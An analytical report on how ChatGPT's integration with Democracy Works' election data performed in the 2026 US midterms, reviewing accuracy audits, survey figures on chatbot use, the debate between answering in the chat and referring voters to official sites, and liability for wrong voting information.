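Los Angeles County's official translations would be a good starting point for a test. Researchers could ask ChatGPT the same questions in all six languages and have fluent speakers compare its answers with the county's text. Dates and addresses would be quick to check, but the speakers should spend most of their time on ID rules and exceptions, where leaving out a condition could cause someone to lose their vote.

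## What was reported once the integration was live

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the integration itself. OpenAI and Democracy Works have released no accuracy figures for it, and no election office seems to have compared ChatGPT's answers with its own records. Journalists and researchers tested ChatGPT in October and November, but they either asked mainly about candidates or didn't separate the answers that used Democracy Works' data from the rest.

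OpenAI may know more than it has published. According to WPXI, the company opened an Election Operations Center that would stay active until officials had counted all the votes. It mainly responded to misinformation and misuse, but Lawson said it also supported people looking for reliable information on when, where and how to vote. If users complained about wrong polling places, the center would have been the obvious place to collect them.

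### Voting questions in October

The closest thing to a test is the analysis that Gardner reported on 26 October for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). The researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions verbatim as their questions, so the questions resemble what people type. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the seven AI products' answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9 percent, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

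ChatGPT was wrong or outdated in one answer in 10, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Claude. ChatGPT did worse than in States United's winter tests, which found no errors. In ISD's June study, about 11 percent of GPT-5.5's English answers fell short, but ISD also failed incomplete answers, so ChatGPT's result here is slightly worse than that comparison suggests.

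Gardner doesn't give the dates needed to tell whether the figure reflects the integration's performance. IFPG had finished the report by 25 October, so at most six days of the sample could have followed OpenAI's update. If the integration went live on 20 October, ChatGPT probably wrote most of these answers without it. If it went live at the start of the month, one wrong answer in 10 would be disappointing for a feature meant to supply checked facts. Gardner also doesn't say how many ChatGPT answers the figure represents, or whether the researchers used ChatGPT itself or OpenAI's developer interface, where the integration may not operate.

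Across the seven products, 32 percent of the answers to voting questions in Spanish were refusals, error messages or blank, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. Only 15 percent of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers were in Spanish. If ChatGPT's links followed that pattern, a Spanish speaker who clicked one to check an answer would usually have landed on an English page.

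IFPG planned a final report with answers collected through Election Day. The report might make it possible to compare ChatGPT's answers before and after 20 October, but the new questions planned for the last week were about election integrity, so there may be few late answers on voting logistics.

The day before the election, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) covered the IFPG results along with NPR's own test of five chatbots. Four of the five listed candidates to vote for when pressed, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. The summary's one example of a wrong deadline came from Claude, which gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than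 the real ones. A chatbot that looks up Michigan's election record should avoid that mistake.

### The Washington Post's voter guides

On 24 October, four days after OpenAI's update, the Washington Post published an investigation that tested chatbots on a harder task, listing the races and candidates for a given address. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) gave six popular chatbots addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of the resulting guides. The country has a little over 3,100 counties, so each address presumably went to only one chatbot. An even split would give each about 500 guides.

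It is unclear when the Post collected the guides. Checking that many and getting replies from the companies would normally take longer than four days, so ChatGPT probably wrote at least some of them before 20 October.

For an address in Missouri, ChatGPT listed a US Senate seat that was not on the ballot in 2026. When asked for a voter guide for an address in Burke County, Georgia, it gave the wrong congressional district and cited myvotega.com, a website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The man who runs the site told the Post it was "a small beta site" and has since corrected the error.

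#### What the 48 and 22 percent measure

The two figures most often repeated from the investigation concern congressional districts. Of the guides, 48 percent didn't name a district, and 22 percent of the rest named the wrong one. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, put "A nearly 48-percent error rate" under the headline, which is easy to misread as the share of guides that named the wrong district.

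| District given in the guide | Share of all guides |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| The right one | About 41% |
| The wrong one | About 11% |

The last two rows follow from the Post's figures (22 percent of the remaining 52 percent is about 11 percent). Leaving out the district is still a serious fault in a voter guide, since every address in the 50 states has a House race in a midterm. But a wrong district is harder for a voter to notice than a missing one, and may lead them to compare candidates who aren't on their ballot.

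These percentages combine all six chatbots. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ did worst, each naming the wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they typically gave no district. The Post published no separate percentage for ChatGPT in its account of these results. If each chatbot wrote about the same number of guides, the figures imply that those three named the wrong district in no more than about 7 percent of their guides, on average. ChatGPT may still have been wrong quite often in the few guides where it named a district.

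The results also come from one address per county, so a Texas county with fewer than 100 residents counts as much as Los Angeles County. A small county usually lies within a single district, which makes the match easier, but less is written about its elections for a chatbot to find. The error rate for a typical voter could therefore be higher or lower than the reported rate.

Jevin West, a co-founder of the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, told the Post that chatbots should be able to handle facts such as where people vote and who is running, because these don't change very quickly. His reasoning fits the Missouri Senate seat, since Senate elections are scheduled years ahead, but it fits House districts less well in 2026, when several states had new maps and older pages still showed the previous boundaries.

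#### What the guides can show about the integration

The Post wrote that OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships for trusted election information "did not prevent significant errors". That is true, but OpenAI has never said that its partnership covers lists of candidates. The integration could return the right polling place and registration deadline for the Missouri address while ChatGPT invented a Senate race in the same reply. OpenAI's spokesperson didn't clarify this distinction, and answered questions about faulty candidate guides by mentioning Democracy Works and ChatGPT's practice of showing its web sources.

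ChatGPT probably wouldn't have included an extra Senate race in its Missouri guide if it had received the Elections API's optional list of contests and candidates. The error may mean that OpenAI leaves that option off, as its description of the integration suggests, or that the feature wasn't running when ChatGPT wrote the guide.

Schaul and Duncan also report that, below its responses to many election questions, ChatGPT added a separate link to a trusted partner's website, where users could look up verified information. The Post doesn't name the partner, but it could be TurboVote or CanIVote.org, the site ChatGPT recommended in 2024. The link's position suggests that software added it after the model had written the answer, in which case it could appear under a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Users couldn't tell from the link whether the answer used any of Democracy Works' data.

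After the Post contacted OpenAI, ChatGPT appeared to change how it responded to requests for voter guides. The Post's results from mid-October may therefore not reflect how ChatGPT answered the same requests on Election Day, 3 November.

### Answers in voters' own accounts

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit carried out while the integration was certainly live. A Princeton University group recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. The participants asked set questions in their own accounts between 31 October and 3 November, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off.

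The researchers tested whether ChatGPT's memory changed the political slant of its answers. Two AI judges rated each answer on a seven-point scale from favouring Democrats to favouring Republicans, and were not shown whether ChatGPT had used its memory. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a very small shift. The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers call these results preliminary.

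Participants asked ChatGPT about the Senate candidates' positions, the administration in office and local election news. They also asked for advice on whom to support. None asked where or how to vote, so the audit gives no evidence about the integration. The participants could easily have asked for their polling places too, which would have tested the feature in voters' own accounts.

### How many people asked chatbots about the election

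Survey estimates of how many people used chatbots for election information vary widely. A Pew survey published in late October found that 8 percent had done so. Wilkins gives this as a share of US voters, but the Algorithms+Elections Project gives it as a share of US adults and Pew's headline refers to Americans, so the figure is probably for adults. Eight percent of US adults would be roughly 21 million people, counting users of any chatbot and questions about any aspect of the election.

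In a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, 40 percent said they had used AI to look up election information, far more than in Pew's survey. The wording probably explains much of the difference. Pew's headline figure covers people who asked chatbots about the 2026 election, while a broader question might also pick up earlier elections and the AI summaries that appear above search results. About 65 percent of Americans say they see those summaries at least sometimes. In a June poll by Anchor Change and the Rainey Center, 9 percent of voters said they had at some point used AI tools to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter, which is close to Pew's result. A figure near 10 percent seems more believable than 40 for the share of people who deliberately put an election question to a chatbot.

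Probably only some of them asked the kind of question the integration answers. The voters in NPR's October report mostly wanted help with candidates. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, had ChatGPT list the races on his ballot, a request similar to the one that the Post found chatbots handled badly. He then told it his political beliefs and spent hours discussing the candidates with it. Others used chatbots to research local races with little news coverage, make tables comparing candidates for governor, or check viral claims.

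NPR's examples come from a handful of people whom a reporter found interesting, so they probably underrepresent routine uses of ChatGPT, such as asking when the polls close. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), published on 3 December, gives a broader picture for Claude. On Election Day, about 10 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. For judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide.

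Claude's users may differ from ChatGPT's, and Election Day is the busiest day for such questions, so these percentages don't necessarily apply to ChatGPT. They do suggest that practical questions about voting were a normal use of a chatbot by November.

### After Election Day

In 2024 OpenAI counted the ChatGPT responses that referred people to CanIVote.org, but it appears to have published no comparable figures for 2026. An equivalent count for the integration would show how often ChatGPT recognised a voting question and looked up the answer. It would be more useful alongside a count of the voting questions that ChatGPT answered some other way.

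After the election, Democracy Works reported 13.5 million election reminders to users of TurboVote, a service separate from the ChatGPT integration. The number of requests that ChatGPT made to the Elections API, if it made live requests, is not public.

Reports of voters whom ChatGPT sent to the wrong place on 3 November are also hard to find. It is unlikely that the integration gave out wrong addresses across a whole state, because poll workers at many sites would probably have noticed the same confusion and reporters would have heard about it. Scattered errors would be much harder to detect. Poll workers redirect people at every election, often because of old registration cards or recent moves, and have little reason to ask each person where they got the address. Someone who stayed home because a chatbot gave them the wrong registration deadline would never reach a poll worker.

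## Answering in the chat or sending voters to official websites

States United and Democracy Works both want people who ask a chatbot about voting to get official information. States United wants chatbots to send voters to their state's election website, while Democracy Works wants the correct answer to appear in the chat because some voters won't follow a link. OpenAI's integration tries to do both.

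### The case for referral

One argument for sending voters to official websites is that the office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it, so a change should appear on its website first. States United argues that no other kind of source is as legally accountable for getting local voting information right, so it treats sending voters to the state site as the most important measure of a useful answer.

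A referral can also protect voters from a chatbot's mistakes, since a link to the state site helps even if the model gets the deadline wrong. States United suggests putting the link in a short banner outside the model's text, where the model can't leave it out. Its example, Claude's banner, links to TurboVote instead of a state site. Democracy Works, the nonprofit that runs TurboVote, has no legal duty to administer elections, so States United evidently accepts a reliable nonprofit as a substitute for the state.

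Links that a model chooses itself offer less protection. In the Scottish election test, chatbots often gave outdated or broken links along with their wrong answers, according to Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* (2026). A banner with a fixed address should avoid most of these failures.

State election officials have mostly argued for referral too. Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, told ABC News in July that the most trusted source is "people who administer elections". New Hampshire's David Scanlan said voters could rely only on local election officials, the secretary of state or the attorney general. His office has repeated that message since 2024, when a robocall used AI to imitate President Biden's voice. Scanlan also thought AI might eventually help officials reach voters quickly.

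Both men were talking about chatbots in general. Public comments from state officials on OpenAI's arrangement with Democracy Works are hard to find, even though their offices supply much of the information.

### The case for answering in the chat

There are about 10,000 election jurisdictions, so voters can take a while to find the right website. Democracy Works calls every added click "a potential drop-off point", but it gives no figures for how often people open the links under AI summaries.

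The Pew Research Center tracked the Google searches of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of visits to results pages with an AI summary, and on 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link in the summary itself on about 1 percent of visits to pages that had one.

Pew's figures cover searches on every subject, and many people presumably didn't click because the summary had answered their question. Someone who asks for a polling place and receives only a link has a much better reason to open it, so the figures don't show that a referral loses 99 percent of voters. Many voters use separate lookup pages. Democracy Works counted 1.7 million unique address lookups in 2024 on its Voting Information Tool, which states and other organisations can add to their websites. It didn't report how many people gave up before reaching the tool.

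Pew's figures are better evidence against relying on readers to catch errors by following links. If about one reader in 100 opens a source, a wrong deadline will mislead nearly everyone who sees it, even if the link underneath is correct. The low click rate favours answering in the chat only if the answers are very accurate.

A stronger argument is that chatbots often answer anyway. When official data are missing, AI systems make something up, according to Democracy Works' *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* (2026). It cites research from May 2026 in which major models got 31 percent of questions about election procedures or redistricting wrong. That figure covers more than voting logistics, and it is much higher than the error rates in States United's tests. But if chatbots without supplied data would realistically answer from memory or web search, the integration should be compared with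 those answers too, not only with a perfect referral.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that a convenient answer encourages people to vote. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a 2024 experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. The group that used an AI voter guide based on Ballotpedia's data reported a greater increase in their intention to vote than the group that used whatever source they preferred. Intentions are weaker evidence than turnout, though, and the guide helped people choose candidates rather than find a polling place.

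### Where the two chief executives agree

In a conversation that States United published on 30 September, its president, Joanna Lydgate, said that finding no factual errors in the second round of tests "didn't mean voters got the information they needed". Luis Lozada, Democracy Works' chief executive, agreed that accuracy and usefulness are separate standards. Both gave incomplete lists of candidates as an example.

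They also agreed that a source should be accountable. Lydgate objected to chatbots using Wikipedia because nobody who administers elections is responsible for what appears there. Lozada thought Wikipedia was generally well maintained, but preferred data from "the jurisdiction itself". Because the election office is responsible for its information, States United wants to send voters there, while Democracy Works wants to collect the information and deliver it elsewhere.

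Lozada's description fits polling places and deadlines better than the candidate lists they had been discussing, because the Elections API gets its candidate data from Ballotpedia. A chatbot using this data might well produce fuller lists, but the lists would come from another nonprofit.

The two positions are compatible in practice. States United recommends that AI companies partner with official data sources to improve candidate lists, and the Elections API returns official links along with its answers.

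### How OpenAI's design meets each concern

OpenAI's design addresses Democracy Works' main concern by putting the answer in the chat, and States United's concern by adding links to official election sources. OpenAI says people can use these links to "check the details for themselves", but Pew found that this kind of click is rare.

Voters would probably use the links more if ChatGPT attached them to something they have to do. After giving a registration deadline, it could link directly to the state's registration form. In the last few days before an election, it could tell voters to enter their address in the official lookup tool before going to vote, because polling places sometimes move. A small source link at the end of an answer gives voters less reason to leave the chat.

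OpenAI's promise is also less specific than States United's recommendation. An "official election source" could be a county's home page or a page about another election. If ChatGPT doesn't recognise a voting question, the answer may have no official link. The Washington Post saw a separate partner link below many election answers, but not all. That link resembles the banner States United wants.

TurboVote may be a better place to send some voters than a state site. Democracy Works says TurboVote's guidance is available in more than 20 languages, while the Elections API's April documentation lists two. A Korean speaker whose county publishes only in English could get more help from TurboVote, but would still need the election office for an official ruling on an unusual case.

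### Companies that use the same data

ChatGPT was one of several products that planned to use information from Democracy Works during the midterms.

| Company or organisation | Announced use in 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Voting logistics in ChatGPT |
| Google | Election information in Search, including AI Mode and AI Overviews, and in the Gemini app |
| Anthropic | Claude's answers about where to vote and what to bring, plus a banner linking to TurboVote |
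| TikTok | US Elections Center |
| MapQuest | Polling place lookup with directions |
| VoteMate | A nonprofit AI assistant that answers questions about a voter's ballot |

Meta may also belong in the table. In February, Democracy Works listed it as a customer that included the data on Facebook and Instagram, but there was no separate announcement for the midterms.

The table leaves out smaller apps that use the voting location data without a partnership. Google offers the same data free to developers, as Democracy Works noted in September, so nobody outside Google is likely to have a full list of these apps.

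Richardson (2026), in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, credited Google's information to "state and local governments and Democracy Works". These sources may overlap, because election offices send their voting locations to Google through the Voting Information Project, which Democracy Works runs.

Democracy Works markets itself as the only organisation that provides comprehensive, nonpartisan election data at this scale. If that is even roughly true, OpenAI would struggle to find a replacement quickly. The nonprofit gets most of its money from charitable giving, so a drop in donations could affect several chatbots at once. If the Elections API failed on Election Day, a company could get many polling places from Google's free service instead. Switching to Google probably wouldn't fix a wrong address, because the same error would probably appear in both.

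### One error in several products

Suppose a county's file assigns the odd-numbered houses on one street to vote at the wrong school, and nobody notices before the data reach the Elections API. A voter in one of those houses asks ChatGPT where to vote and gets the wrong school. The voter then asks Claude, which gives the same answer, and opens MapQuest, which offers directions there. All three products may have used the same record, in which case comparing them would not reveal the error.

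When chatbots share a supplier, comparing their answers is less useful for catching mistakes, although sharing doesn't by itself make any one answer more likely to be wrong. If two chatbots each gave a wrong address 1 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong for about one voter in 10,000. If all their mistakes came from the same faulty records, both would be wrong for one in 100. A shared error could also affect far more people in one place, which would matter most in a close local contest.

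But chatbots can make the same mistake without sharing a supplier. In ISD's June tests, five of the six models gave the same outdated deadline for Arizona voters to fix a ballot signature. Election officials could not have corrected those answers by changing a single record.

With the Elections API, the county in the example could correct its file once, although products that store copies would take longer to show the change. Without it, an election office would have to contact each AI company, and a small county doesn't have the staff or contacts to do that in the last week before an election.

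A shared supplier is probably better for voters than having each company collect polling place data itself, because the data is hard to maintain and most companies would do it less thoroughly. Sharing one would be safer if, before each election, companies checked the polling places listed for a sample of addresses against official lookup tools that don't use Democracy Works' data.

A dispute about the supplier, like an error in its data, can affect more than one chatbot. Stoll criticized both OpenAI and Anthropic over Democracy Works' liberal donors, and a voter who distrusts the nonprofit can't avoid its data just by switching chatbots.

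### Who answers for a wrong deadline

Someone who missed the registration deadline because of a chatbot's answer would probably lose their vote no matter who was at fault, since an election office can't normally reopen registration for one person. It could also be hard to find out who was at fault. The office might have published the wrong date, Democracy Works might have entered it incorrectly, or ChatGPT might have changed "received by" to "postmarked by".

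The election office is responsible for what it publishes, but not for how ChatGPT words it. Democracy Works answers to its customers. Its Elections API page advertises service-level agreements, which are promises to customers about things like uptime, but voters who use ChatGPT are not a party to them.

OpenAI writes the answer, but its terms of use have placed much of the risk on the user. In the December 2024 version, OpenAI told users not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of factual information, and limited its own liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. The current terms may differ, and a court might not enforce every part of them, but a voter would have little reason to expect compensation.

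It still makes the most sense for OpenAI to respond first to a voter's complaint, because the voter asked ChatGPT and OpenAI is best placed to compare the reply with the data it received. If the data were wrong, OpenAI could pass the complaint to Democracy Works, which could check with the election office.

#### Reporting a mistake

The Elections API's results link to a page for reporting errors, which would be the most direct way to correct a bad record, but OpenAI has not said whether ChatGPT shows that link. ChatGPT users can mark a response as bad and add a comment, but it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI forwards complaints about polling places to Democracy Works. A voter who needs an answer the same day is better off calling the election office.

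#### Pressure from Congress

Some members of Congress want AI companies to accept more responsibility. In a joint letter sent in May, they argued that the companies' duties increasingly resembled a publisher's or broadcaster's more than a software maker's (Office of Rep. Lawler, *Joint Letter to AI Companies on Election*, 2026). They asked the companies to answer a list of questions in writing within 30 days, including which data sources they use to train their models.

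Four Democrats, Senators Alex Padilla and Mark Warner and Representatives James Himes and Joseph Morelle, wrote to technology companies on 19 October. They wanted stronger safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content, according to *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Democracy Works published a reply, although the letter was addressed to the companies. Neither letter creates a legal duty to voters.

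OpenAI keeps many users' chats, so if ChatGPT gives out a wrong polling place, the company could identify the signed-in users who received it and send them the right address before the polls close. A newspaper that made the same mistake could publish a correction, but it couldn't tell which readers had seen the error. OpenAI has not announced any plan to send such corrections.
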